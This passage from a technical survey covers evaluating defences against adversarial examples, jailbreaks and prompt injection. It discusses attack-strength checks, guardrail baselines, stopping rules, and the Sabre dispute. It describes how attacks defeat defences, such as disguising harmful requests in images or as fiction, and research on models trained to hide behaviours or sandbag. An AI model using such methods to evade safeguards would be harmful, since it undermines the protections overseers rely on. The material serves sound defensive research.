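The rate also depends on what the original authors claimed. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) re-tests several jailbreak defences with an attack tailored to each, and describes the results as "not a correction of the original papers", because the defences had originally faced easier attacks. That description fits papers that claimed only that a defence stopped the attacks they tried, but not papers that claimed robustness throughout a threat model. Tramèr and colleagues say that their results do not rule out some value in the technique behind a failed claim, but that its supporters would need a strong adaptive evaluation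 to show it.

A defence can also fail later because the system has changed. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against its successor, Fable 5. After a minor update to Fable 5, the rate rose to 8.19%. The study attributes much of Fable 5's apparent advantage against adaptive search to more frequent refusals, so the lower rate did not necessarily mean the model was harder to break once it engaged with a request.

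Adversarial training and mathematical proofs have the best record, largely because their claims are narrower. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, eight years after the ICLR study. But adversarial training works poorly for large models, reduces accuracy on unaltered images, and does not protect against types of alteration left out of training. The same paper notes that proofs for one common method usually cover only the smallest of the changes that people can't see.

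Researchers have also attacked defences that come with proofs of robustness. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) cites one such attack, the "Shadow Attack" by Ghiasi and colleagues. A proof covers changes only up to a certain size, and an attacker who can make larger changes without anyone noticing has no reason to stay within that limit.

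## How can researchers show that their attack was able to succeed?

An attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak, and the results look the same either way. Researchers can tell which by running the attack in a setting where it should succeed. If it fails there too, its failure against the defence is little evidence that the defence is strong.

Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defence paper to a mathematical proof. A reader who finds a mistake in a proof can reject the proof without disproving the theorem. Similarly, a reader who shows that the paper's attack was too weak undermines its claim of robustness, even if nobody has broken the defence.

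### Results that cannot be right

The cheapest checks look for results that no working attack could produce. Carlini and colleagues recommend several for image classifiers.

An attack should succeed at least as often when larger alterations are allowed. A limit of 0.2 per pixel permits every alteration that a limit of 0.1 permits, so an attacker with the higher limit could reuse the smaller alterations. If the success rate falls as the limit rises, something is wrong with the attack's search for alterations.

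An attack with no limit on how much it can change an image must succeed on every image, because the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. If its success rate is below 100%, the researchers have applied it incorrectly.

The grey-square check from the 2019 checklist works because no pixel is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey, so an attack with a limit of 0.5 can turn any image into a grey square. With ten equally common digits, a classifier that sees only grey squares will be right about 10% of the time. If a paper reports higher accuracy at that limit, its attack missed a change it was allowed to make.

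Reviewers don't always notice when an attack isn't working properly. Carlini describes a defence paper accepted at IEEE S&P 2024, a leading computer security conference, that reported more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when attackers could change each pixel by up to 0.5. The paper also reported 94% accuracy under attack and 83% without one, so leaving the images alone would have worked better than the attack. Carlini changed one line of the evaluation code and the accuracy fell to 0%. A paper at the previous year's conference reported that attackers succeeded only about 30% of the time when they could change each pixel by up to 2.5, although a change of 1 is enough to replace any image with any other.

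These checks can reveal a broken attack, but passing them doesn't prove that an attack is good. An attack may succeed at very large perturbation limits, where almost any change works, and still miss rare adversarial examples at the limit where the paper claims robustness.

### Switching parts of the defence off

Researchers can also attack the same system with the defence removed or weakened. Many defences include components unrelated to security, such as a step that restores lost accuracy. Carlini and colleagues suggest keeping those components and removing the rest. If the attack still fails, the remaining components are probably interfering with it. If the defence has an adjustable strength, lowering it should let the attack succeed. Researchers who invent an attack should also try it on defences that others have already broken, or on a model they have deliberately made insecure, because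 it is easy to design an attack that never works.

For defences that rely on randomness, Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random choices and checking that the attack then succeeds, but the result can be hard to interpret. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) fixed the randomness in three defences and found that most of the robustness remained. One of them, DiffPure, adds random noise to an image and then uses an image-generating model to clean it. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise each time, 67% with one fixed noise pattern, and 83% when it alternated between two patterns. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the cleaning provides most of the protection, but the same figures could come from an attack that is weak against every version.

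Fixing the randomness allows a more direct check, because the model then always gives the same answer to the same image. Lucas and colleagues propose a brute-force search through part of the space of small alterations to that image. If the search finds an adversarial example that the attack missed, the attack needs improvement.

Even a well-known attack may give a misleading result if researchers run it from the wrong software library. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which tested 102 attacks on nine image classifiers and scored each by how close it came to the best result any of them achieved. The improved PGD from AutoAttack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another, because of details such as the number of restarts and the measure of error. However, AttackBench only compares attacks with one another, so it can't reveal an adversarial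 example that all of them miss.

### The binarization test

Zimmermann and colleagues solve this problem by building a classifier that is guaranteed to have an adversarial example, while leaving most of the defended model unchanged. In a typical image classifier, every layer except the last forms the feature extractor, which turns the image into a list of numbers. The last layer, called the readout, turns those numbers into an answer. The test keeps the feature extractor and replaces the readout.

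For each test image, the researchers do the following:

1. They make many copies of the image (usually 999) with random alterations smaller than the threat model allows, and usually one copy with an alteration of exactly the maximum size.
2. They run the original and all the copies through the feature extractor.
3. They train a new readout that gives one label to the original and the slightly altered copies, and another label to the maximally altered copy. If the readout can't separate the two groups perfectly, they skip the image.
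4. They run the paper's original attack on this new two-class classifier.
5. They let a random search make about as many tries as the attack did.

The maximally altered copy is within the threat model and gets a different label from the original, so it is an adversarial example. An attack that finds no adversarial example has missed one that is known to exist. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds.

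The random search shows how hard the test is. If random search does nearly as well as the attack, the attack's high score is not evidence that it works well. Researchers can make the test harder by moving the boundary between the two labels closer to the maximally altered copy, which leaves fewer adversarial examples to find. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. The attack passes if it still clearly beats random search at that difficulty.

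They applied the test to thirteen published defences, using 512 small photos and a pass mark of 0.95. The original attacks on eleven of the defences failed the test. All thirteen defences, including two that nobody had broken before, were much weaker than first reported.

One of those two, by Sarkar and colleagues, had an attack that scored 0.04, meaning it found an adversarial example for only 4% of the images, although every image had at least one. Zimmermann and colleagues looked at the evaluation code and found that some of the model's internal statistics kept changing during the attack. When they froze these statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0. The repaired attack then reduced the real defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

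### Defences with a detector

Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious images, so an attack has to fool both the classifier and the detector. For these defences, Zimmermann and colleagues choose a maximally altered copy that the detector accepts, which guarantees that an undetected adversarial example exists.

An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this test, because the detector's developers tuned it for a different task and it may reject almost nothing here. The researchers therefore add an inverted test, in which they reverse the detector's decisions, so the attack has to find an adversarial example that the detector would normally reject. An attack must pass both tests, since one that passes only the first or only the second probably ignores the detector.

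The other newly broken defence, by Yang and colleagues, had a detector. The original attack on it targeted only the classifier and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that also matches the internal features of an ordinary image. This attack scored 0.99 and cut the defence's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

### Mistakes the test makes

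Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack was designed to change the classifier's prediction when it should have been designed to make the prediction wrong. If the classifier had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test can't detect this error because its two-class classifier always labels the original image correctly. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

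Four later attacks failed the test even though they had badly damaged the real defences. A mediocre attack can still beat a weak defence, so the test score matters when an attack finds no adversarial examples.

A perfect score doesn't show that the attack would find every weakness, since a planted adversarial example may be easier to find than a natural one. All thirteen original evaluations were flawed, so the study doesn't show how often the test would wrongly reject a good evaluation of a strong defence. The standard version of the test works only for models with a simple linear readout, and Zimmermann and colleagues want researchers who propose more unusual defences to design their own.

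### Why language models need different checks

Most of these checks require researchers to measure the size of an attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that attacks on language models have no meaningful limit on size, so researchers can't raise the limit as a check, and they have no equivalent of the grey square. Checking that an unlimited attack succeeds isn't much use either, because a user can ask a model to repeat a piece of harmful text, and if it does, the attack has succeeded without revealing a new weakness.

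Researchers can test an attack on small problems with known solutions. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) ran two automated attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, a model trained to avoid toxic language. Neither succeeded more than 8% of the time. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, they built such a test on GPT-2, a small, older model.

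After the word "Barack", GPT-2 almost always produces "Obama", whatever text comes before. But if the text is "The first name [Barack", it will probably produce a closing bracket. The researchers looked for cases like this by placing up to a million different token sequences in front of a fixed piece of text and recording what GPT-2 produced next. They picked outputs that occurred about once in a million tries and tested whether the attacks could find a sequence that produced them. The brute-force search had already found one for each output, so a solution always existed.

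ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA 3.1%. Given ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. Their failure against Vicuna was therefore very weak evidence that Vicuna was robust.

The test has a narrow scope. It uses harmless outputs from a small model and suits programs that search for strings of tokens. It can't assess attacks in which a person invents a story or slowly builds up to a request over a conversation.

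### Undefended baselines

The simplest control for a language model is to run the same attack without the defence. The attack's failure against the defence is informative only if it often succeeds without one. *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that its defences stopped every attack in 400 evaluations. But the attacks succeeded only 20–30% of the time without a defence, and some types hardly worked. At a 20% success rate, four out of five attacks would have failed anyway, so they were too weak to show how good the defence is.

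Some newer evaluations record why each attack failed. *PIArena* (2026) describes a prompt-injection attack that checks whether the defence caught the injected text or the model ignored it. The attacker then makes the text less conspicuous if it was caught, or more forceful if it was ignored.

*BASIS* (2026) separates injections that work on the undefended model from those that don't. Its attack success rate is the number of working injections that get past the defence, divided by the total number of injections. Suppose a tester has 1,000 injections, of which 100 work without the defence and 50 still work with it. The success rate is only 5%, but the defence missed half of the injections that worked without it, so readers need both figures.

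Researchers should measure the baseline for an adaptive attack by running the whole attack again on the undefended model with the same budget. Replaying text written to get past a filter could make the baseline too low, because that text may work badly on a model that has no filter. Nasr and colleagues ran such a baseline for their search attack on GPT-5 Mini. The attack had a 75% success rate without Spotlighting, which shows that it could work on that model.

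Researchers also need a control for the judge, since it may miss successful attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sends each harmful request both plainly and inside a jailbreak, and checks its automated judges against responses labelled by people.

### How many refusals belong to the guardrail

A guardrail is a filter placed in front of a model, and the model can also refuse requests on its own. Papers usually count both kinds of refusal together, but Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted them separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. They tested WildGuard, a guardrail that reads only text. When it blocks a request, a fixed message replaces the model's response, so the researchers could count its blocks exactly. They then used a judge to count the model's own refusals in the remaining responses.

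They tested WildGuard with two open models that accept both text and images. The attacker either put the harmful request in an image or disguised it, for example as a programming task. The table gives the results per 100 requests.

| What the guardrail read | Guardrail blocks | Model refusals | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
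| the disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| the original request, before the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The last row can't happen in real use, where a guardrail receives only the attacker's version of the request. It can happen in a test if the evaluation code passes the original request to the defence by mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that the published code for another defence, ECSO, has no way to distinguish the two versions. In their tests, ECSO's largest apparent benefit was a 63-point drop in attack success. When they gave ECSO only what the attacker had sent, the drop was 3 points and not statistically significant. They found similar risks in other evaluation code, but no other published result that was clearly affected.

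Researchers need an undefended baseline to measure the guardrail's benefit. Its share of refusals can overstate that benefit, because the model might have refused the same requests anyway. WildGuard reduced attack success by 9 to 20 percentage points against disguised requests, and by 38 to 59 points when it could read the original requests.

When a model refuses most harmful requests by itself, researchers can fail to notice that a guardrail blocks none of them. Zhang and colleagues put plainly written harmful requests into images and tested one such model with a text-only guardrail and with one that could also read images. With the text-only guardrail, the system refused 91 of 100 requests, but all of those refusals came from the model. With the other guardrail, the system refused all 100, and the guardrail itself blocked 99. The difference between guardrails was obvious on Pixtral-12B,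 which often answers such requests. Attacks succeeded 60% of the time without a guardrail, about 60% with either of two text-only guardrails, and 2% with the one that could read images. Researchers should therefore test a guardrail on at least one model that rarely refuses by itself.

The study covers only a few models and defences, so the exact percentages may not apply to others. A system whose guardrail does nothing may also be safe for other reasons.

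### Planted weaknesses

Researchers can also plant a weakness in a language model and see whether their method finds it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. The researchers then tried to recover the abilities without it. Further training on a few good examples was often enough. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a password-locked model and a second version designed to be harder to unlock. Its method doesn't use the password, since a tester who knew it could unlock the abilities directly.

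*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extensive example, a set of 56 models. Each was given one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and then trained not to admit to it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. The investigator using only chat missed the behaviour in almost two-thirds of runs, so one unsuccessful investigation is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour.

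The scores also depended on what the researchers had planted and how, so testing on a single planted weakness could make the same method look excellent or poor. Ordinary chat revealed a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, and much less often on models that had learned it from example conversations.

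Older models can serve as a rougher control, because researchers already know that many of them are vulnerable. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. The attacking model also beat human attackers on a set of prompt-injection challenges. If such an attack later fails on a new model, a simple fault in the attack is a less likely explanation, because the attack has worked before. The new model may still have kinds of weaknesses that the older ones did not.

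Researchers who study jailbreaks and prompt injection don't yet seem to have an equivalent of AuditBench. They would need a varied collection of defended models with known gaps in their defences, and an agreed pass mark like the 0.95 for image classifiers. For the recruiter's tool, the developers could build a filter that misses hidden instructions written in one unusual style, then check whether the attack finds the gap without any information about it. Running the attack on a collection of such filters would give a rough estimate of q1 in Kaur's formula, which is how often an attack beats a weak defence. The estimate would be too high if real gaps were harder to find than planted ones.

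Such controls may matter more for language models than they did for image classifiers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that outsiders broke more than 50 published defences in earlier research, but predicts that they will re-test fewer language-model defences because the attacks cost far more to run. Nasr and colleagues have since re-tested twelve. If no outsider attacks a defence, the authors' own controls may be the only evidence that their attack could have worked.

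## Can the results themselves show when to stop?

Once researchers know that an attack can work, they still have to decide how long to run it. They could base this on the results, stopping when the attack no longer improves, when it rarely reveals anything new, or when the defence has survived several campaigns in a row. Such rules can show that continuing one attack would reveal little more. They can also make a weak defence look strong, because a tester who watches the results can stop when they favour the defence.

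### When an attack stops improving

For attacks on image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the number of optimiser steps for at least a few images. The curve should rise and then level off. If it is still rising at the end, the attack needs more steps. They also suggest doubling the number of steps, which tests the same thing with a single comparison.

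A plateau shows only that more steps don't help this attack with these settings. PGD with a badly chosen step size, for example, stalls early and passes the doubling test, even if a better-tuned version would succeed. Every attack also relies on assumptions about the model, and Carlini and colleagues warn that no attack is the strongest against every model. After a plateau, the tester therefore learns more from a different attack than from a longer run of the same one. The new attack has to differ substantially from the first. Running both PGD and the older Basic Iterative Method adds little, because they differ only in PGD's random first step.

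Plateaus are harder to recognise with language models, where success can come in bursts. In contests staged by Jain and colleagues, attackers had beaten Claude in 12 of 315 after three attempts, 13 after five and 23 after ten. Someone who stopped after five attempts could have mistaken the small rise from 12 to 13 for a plateau.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) draws a similar curve for AI agents. Testers try a list of attack strategies on each harmful task and record the position of the first one that works. The resulting "discovery curve" shows the share of tasks on which an attack has succeeded by each point in the list. If every strategy fails, they record the position as infinity, although a strategy that isn't on the list might still work.

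### Counting kinds of failure

Software testers have the same problem with fuzzers, which are programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to find faults. A fuzzer can run forever. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices as secure. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, and the company relied mostly on its researchers' experience.

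*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method from ecology. Ecologists who collect insects in a rainforest can't find every species, but they can estimate how much they have missed. If many species appear only once in the sample, many others are probably missing from it. Böhme treats each input to a program as an insect and each kind of behaviour, such as a path through the code, as a species.

The Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during their wartime work on Enigma ciphers, turns this idea into a number:

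chance that the next input reveals a new species ≈ f1/n

Here f1 is the number of species seen exactly once, and n is the number of inputs.

Suppose testers make 200 independent attacks on a chatbot and sort its failures into types, such as revealing private data or insulting the user. Six types occur exactly once. The estimated chance that the next attack produces a new type is 6/200, or 3%, so the testers can expect to need about 33 more attacks to find one.

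The formula follows from the expected number of species seen exactly once. If species i turns up with probability p_i on each input, that number after n inputs is the sum of n × p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n−1) over all species. Dividing by n gives the sum of p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n−1), which is the probability that the last input revealed a new species.

Böhme also gives formulas for estimating what further testing would find. If f2 species have occurred exactly twice, the estimated number of unseen species is f1²/(2 × f2). In the chatbot example, with three such types, the estimate is six unseen types, and another 200 attempts would reduce the chance of a new discovery from 3% to about 1.1%. The testers can then decide whether the extra attempts are worth making.

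These figures are rough because they rest on only nine types of failure. They also depend on how the testers sort the failures. If they count two of the six single failures as the same type, only four types occurred once, and the estimate falls to 2%.

Fuzzers produce much larger samples. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer, AFL, on an image-processing library for a week. The table shows the first day.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
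|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance of a new path per input | 7 in a million | 8 in ten million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

The last row shows why testers shouldn't simply wait for a long gap between discoveries. New paths had become about nine times rarer by the end of the day, but one happened to turn up 31 seconds before the day ended.

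No input crashed the library all week, but the estimate is still useful because the first crash would count as a new species. The chance that the next input causes a crash therefore can't exceed the chance that it reveals a new species. This bound covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate and faults the testers' tools can detect. For a language model, the judge has to detect the failures.

### What adaptive search does to the estimate

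The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the chance of producing each species stays the same throughout the test. Many fuzzers break this assumption by keeping inputs that reached new code and generating variants of them. This makes them more likely to reach nearby code as the test goes on, so their early results understate what they can find later.

In 2018 Böhme expected this bias to shrink as a test went on, and found the estimates reasonably accurate for AFL. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the usual estimators substantially underestimate the risk for fuzzers that learn. If an engineer stops when the estimated risk reaches an acceptable level, the test might have to run many times longer before the true risk reaches that level. The estimators would also underestimate the risk from attackers who learn from failed attempts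 on a language model.

Researchers have proposed two corrections. The Reset estimator ignores results from before the fuzzer last added a useful input to its collection. The Mean Local estimator calculates a figure for each input in the collection, then averages them, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each input. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) tested both on eight programs. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, Reset's estimates were about 2,600 times too low and Mean Local's about 70 times too high. An estimate that is too high is the safer error, because it leads testers to continue longer than necessary.

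Lee and Böhme's own version of Mean Local was still about 33 times too high. It corrects a different mistake, which occurs when one input reveals many new behaviours at once. In their illustration, the hundredth input enters a rarely used part of a program, and the number of behaviours seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The Good-Turing formula then gives 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that showed at least one such behaviour. Three of the hundred did, so their estimate is 3%.

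When they applied this method to fuzzers that don't learn, it made stopping decisions much more accurate. For the database program SQLite, the chance of a new discovery fell to one in 10,000 after about 5.5 hours. The new estimate reached that level after 5.8 hours, while the Good-Turing estimate hadn't reached it after 24 hours. The same correction would suit tests of AI agents. If one attack makes an agent leak a file, send an email and delete the evidence, the tester should count one attempt that revealed something new, not three.

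### When nothing has turned up

Discovery rates are least useful when no attempt has succeeded. If the testers count only types of failure, f1 is then zero, and so is the estimated chance of finding a failure. But 200 unsuccessful attempts can't rule out that the next one will succeed.

Lee and Böhme avoid this by replacing zero with one, which gives 1/n. When an input in the fuzzer's collection has no behaviour seen exactly once, the Mean Local estimator uses 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of times the fuzzer has picked that input. After 200 clean attempts, either rule would give about 0.5%, but that figure comes from a convention for avoiding a zero and is not a measurement. The zero-success bound for the same record is 1.5%, and testers can calculate it without sorting anything into species.

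Fuzzers can usually avoid the problem because they also count harmless behaviour. The image library never crashed, but AFL found more than 5,000 paths through its code. A chatbot that refuses every request gives testers much less to count. Sorting its refusals into a few broad types won't help them decide when to stop, because each type will soon have occurred many times and the estimate will return to zero. Treating every new wording as a separate type won't help either, because nearly every refusal will be unique and the estimate will approach 100%.

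### Stopping after a clean streak

A tester might instead continue until several campaigns in a row have failed to break the defence. Suppose the tester requires five failures in a row, each campaign has a 30% chance of breaking the defence, and nobody changes the defence between campaigns. The first five campaigns will all fail only 17% of the time. But if the tester restarts the count after each break, five failures in a row are certain to come eventually.

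Let p be the break rate, q = 1 − p the chance of a clean campaign, and N the length of the streak. The average number of campaigns needed is

(1 − q^N)/(p × q^N).

To see why, let E_N be the average number of campaigns needed for a streak of N. The tester first needs a streak of N − 1 and then runs one more campaign. With probability p, that campaign breaks the defence and the tester starts again. So E_N = E_(N−1) + 1 + p × E_N, which gives E_N = (E_(N−1) + 1)/q, where q = 1 − p. With a 30% break rate, the averages for streaks of one to five are 1.4, 3.5, 6.4, 10.5 and 16.5 campaigns.

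| Break rate | Chance that the first five are clean | Average campaigns until five clean in a row | Average campaigns until ten clean in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 6.9 | 19 |
| 30% | 17% | 16.5 | 115 |
| 50% | 3% | 62 | 2,046 |

In those 16.5 campaigns, the attack succeeds about five times. About half of testers would get their streak within 12 campaigns, and 73% within 20. If they reported only that the defence had "survived five consecutive campaigns", readers would not learn that the attack had broken it several times.

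Five clean campaigns would rule out break rates above 45% if the tester had planned exactly five. A clean streak at the end of a longer test doesn't support even that weak conclusion. The complete record is much more informative. Attacks succeeded in five of the 16 campaigns, which suggests a break rate of around 30%.

### Why the stopping rule matters

Optional stopping means using the results so far to decide whether to continue. Statisticians disagree about how much it matters. Suppose two testers each run ten campaigns, and only the tenth succeeds. One planned to run ten, and the other planned to stop at the first success. Both want to know whether they can rule out a break rate of 30% or more.

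A frequentist asks how often a defence with a 30% break rate would do at least this well under each plan. In ten planned campaigns, it would break at most once 15% of the time, so the first tester can't rule out a 30% break rate at the usual 5% level. Under the second tester's plan, it would survive the first nine campaigns only 4% of the time, so the second tester can rule it out. The testers saw the same results but reached different conclusions because their plans differed in which other results were possible.

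A Bayesian asks how probable the actual results are at each possible break rate p. The probability is p(1 − p)^9 for both testers, so the plan makes no difference. If they considered every break rate equally likely beforehand, both would now be 89% confident that the rate is below 30%.

A frequentist wants a method that rarely misleads, whatever the true break rate is. A Bayesian's conclusions are right on average over the break rates that seemed plausible beforehand, but may do badly at a particular rate. Bayesian reasoning can't justify reporting only a clean streak either, because the analysis must use the complete record.

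Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who keeps checking the p-value of an ordinary frequentist test will eventually get a significant result, even if there is nothing to find.

### Tests that allow constant checking

Sequential tests solve this problem, and some work like a series of bets. Suppose a tester wants to show that a defence's break rate is below 30%. The tester starts with a score of 1 and bets that the rate is 10%. Each clean campaign multiplies the score by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, because a clean result is that many times as likely at a rate of 10% as at 30%. Each break multiplies it by 0.1/0.3, or one third.

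If the break rate really is 30%, the expected multiplier is 0.7 × (0.9/0.7) + 0.3 × (0.1/0.3) = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. At higher break rates it tends to shrink. Statisticians call a score with this property an e-process. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) gives the rule that makes it useful, known as Ville's inequality:

P(the score ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

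For an error rate α of 5%, the threshold is 20. The tester can check the score after every campaign and stop at any time. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) notes that the guarantee holds even if the researchers stop because they have run out of money.

If the first 12 campaigns are all clean, the score rises above 20. Each break adds between four and five to the number of clean campaigns needed to pass 20. After 16 campaigns with five breaks, the score is about 0.07, even if the last five campaigns were all clean.

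A tester who had planned nine campaigns in advance could rule out a 30% break rate if none of them produced a break. The sequential tester could match this by betting on a break rate of zero, but a single break would then reduce the score to zero permanently. A bet that lets the score recover after a break requires three more campaigns.

Testers can also use a confidence sequence, a range of plausible failure rates that remains valid at every sample size at once. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) samples responses from a language model and stops once the whole range lies below or above an acceptable limit. After n responses, the range extends either side of the observed failure rate by

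√(ln(2 log2(2n)/δ)/(2n)),

where δ is the permitted chance of error. With δ at 5%, the range after 200 clean responses still extends to 12%, compared with 1.5% for a sample size fixed in advance. Getting it below 5% takes about 1,220 clean responses, compared with 59. This formula is especially wasteful for rare failures because it has the same width whatever the observed rate. It also assumes independent responses to an unchanging prompt, so it doesn't suit an attacker who learns.

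### Sequential tests in red teaming

Zhou and colleagues apply betting to audits in which the auditor uses earlier results to choose each test case, as red teams do. They say that a system has a failure mode if its average score falls below a chosen threshold on some group of inputs that isn't too rare. In their experiments, the group had to make up at least 5% of inputs.

The audit runs two tests side by side. The first is a bet against the claim that the system has no failure mode, and the system fails the audit if the bet succeeds. The second is a bet against the claim that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode, and the system passes if that bet succeeds.

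An auditor can fail a system early, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no test can usefully pass one early. The auditor must set a testing budget in advance, and until they have used it up, any test that passes a bad system at most 5% of the time will also pass a good one at most 5% of the time. The results so far can't rule out that an auditor who adapts is about to find a failure. Testers who want to report that a defence passed therefore need a minimum amount of testing as well as a stopping rule.

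The result of an audit also depends on how good the auditor is. In simulations with science questions, an auditor who already knew where the system was weak could detect the failure after 15 to 25 answers. Auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed flawed systems. Those passes were formally correct because each applied only to that particular audit, but Zhou and colleagues warn that readers could mistake them for evidence of robustness. Their paper shows that a pass certifies the whole system only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failure mode that exists.

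They also audited a language model that extracts social information from clinical notes. The model agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% in its worst category. Their adaptive auditor was not given the categories, but it learned to concentrate on the weak ones.

These experiments measured ordinary accuracy, not resistance to attack. The 5% minimum is a serious limitation for security because the inputs that make up a jailbreak may be a tiny fraction of all possible inputs, so a system could pass the audit and still have many jailbreaks.

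### An openly reported early stop

Few tests of this kind are perfectly planned, so researchers also need a way to report a stop that depended on the results. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, for example, Tava (2026) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other to see whether the attacks became less varied. Each round had two training updates for the attacker and one for the defender.

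Tava measured how much the attacker's attempts at the same harmful request varied, and divided this by the variation before training, so a ratio of 1 means no change. Before training began, Tava specified that diversity would count as reduced if the ratio and its whole 95% interval were below 0.75 and the attacker was still effective. The study checked this every four rounds in three separate runs.

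| Check | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Runs that met the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 4 | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) | 0.84 (0.77–0.93) | 0.79 (0.71–0.87) | none |
| Round 8 | 0.67 (0.59–0.754) | 0.77 (0.69–0.88) | 0.79 (0.70–0.89) | none |
| Round 12 | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | all three |

Training ended after round 12. Tava calls this "a data-dependent stop" and explains that the budget played a part, but the decision came after measurements in all three runs had fallen below the threshold. The paper warns that its intervals don't account for the early stop or the repeated checks. It also lists work left undone, including further rounds, more runs, a planned budget check and tests on requests Tava had set aside.

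The warning matters because the ratio fluctuated. In run 1 it rose from 0.66 to 0.83 within two attacker updates before falling again, so stopping at a low point could exaggerate the effect. Tava took the final measurements after deciding to stop, but 47% to 74% of the texts in them had also appeared in the measurements just before, so the final measurements do not independently confirm the result. Attacks also grew longer during training, which affects the measure. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, all three final intervals extended above 0.75.

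The decline is probably real, since diversity fell during training in all three runs. Its size is less certain because of the early stop. Tava could have reduced that uncertainty by testing the final attackers on the 208 requests set aside from the same benchmark, because results on those requests had not influenced the decision to stop.

In the last three updates, 63% of the successful attacks presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical, compared with none of the 20 successes before training. If an attacker keeps repeating one kind of attack, the discovery rate for new types of failure may fall even though the defence still has many other weaknesses.

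## What counts as a result when a defence is patched and attacked again?

When an attack succeeds, developers usually patch the defence and test it again. The patched version is a different system, so earlier test results may not apply to it. A long history of attacks and patches can mean that the defence has improved, or only that its developers kept changing it until the attackers stopped.

### The Sabre dispute

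*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed a defence for image classifiers that filters out adversarial noise and then reconstructs the image. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper for its May 2024 meeting. As mentioned earlier, the paper reported an impossibly high accuracy when attackers could turn every image grey.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) traced the problem to the evaluation code, which replaced the gradient of Sabre's filtering step with an approximation. Evaluators do this when a step has no usable gradient, but Sabre's filter had one, so the approximation was unnecessary and gave the attack an inaccurate gradient. Carlini changed one line to restore the true gradient, and Sabre's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

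Diallo and Patras replied that their first code release had been incomplete, and they released a new version. It contained a component that the paper had not described, which included a step that rounds numbers. The precision of the rounding depended on the size of attack the defence expected. By the formula in the code, the step kept one decimal place at the usual attack limit for small colour photos and none at the usual limit for handwritten digits.

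Rounding hides the gradient, because a tiny change to a number usually leaves the rounded value the same. This time the attack needed an approximation, which the code didn't include. Carlini added one by changing one line, and robust accuracy fell below baseline levels. He sent the authors this second attack in late March 2024.

They answered that the new version was also incomplete and needed another adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. Carlini says he emailed them six times over six weeks without receiving the code or a description of the change. He published his account on 6 May, and the third version arrived about three weeks later.

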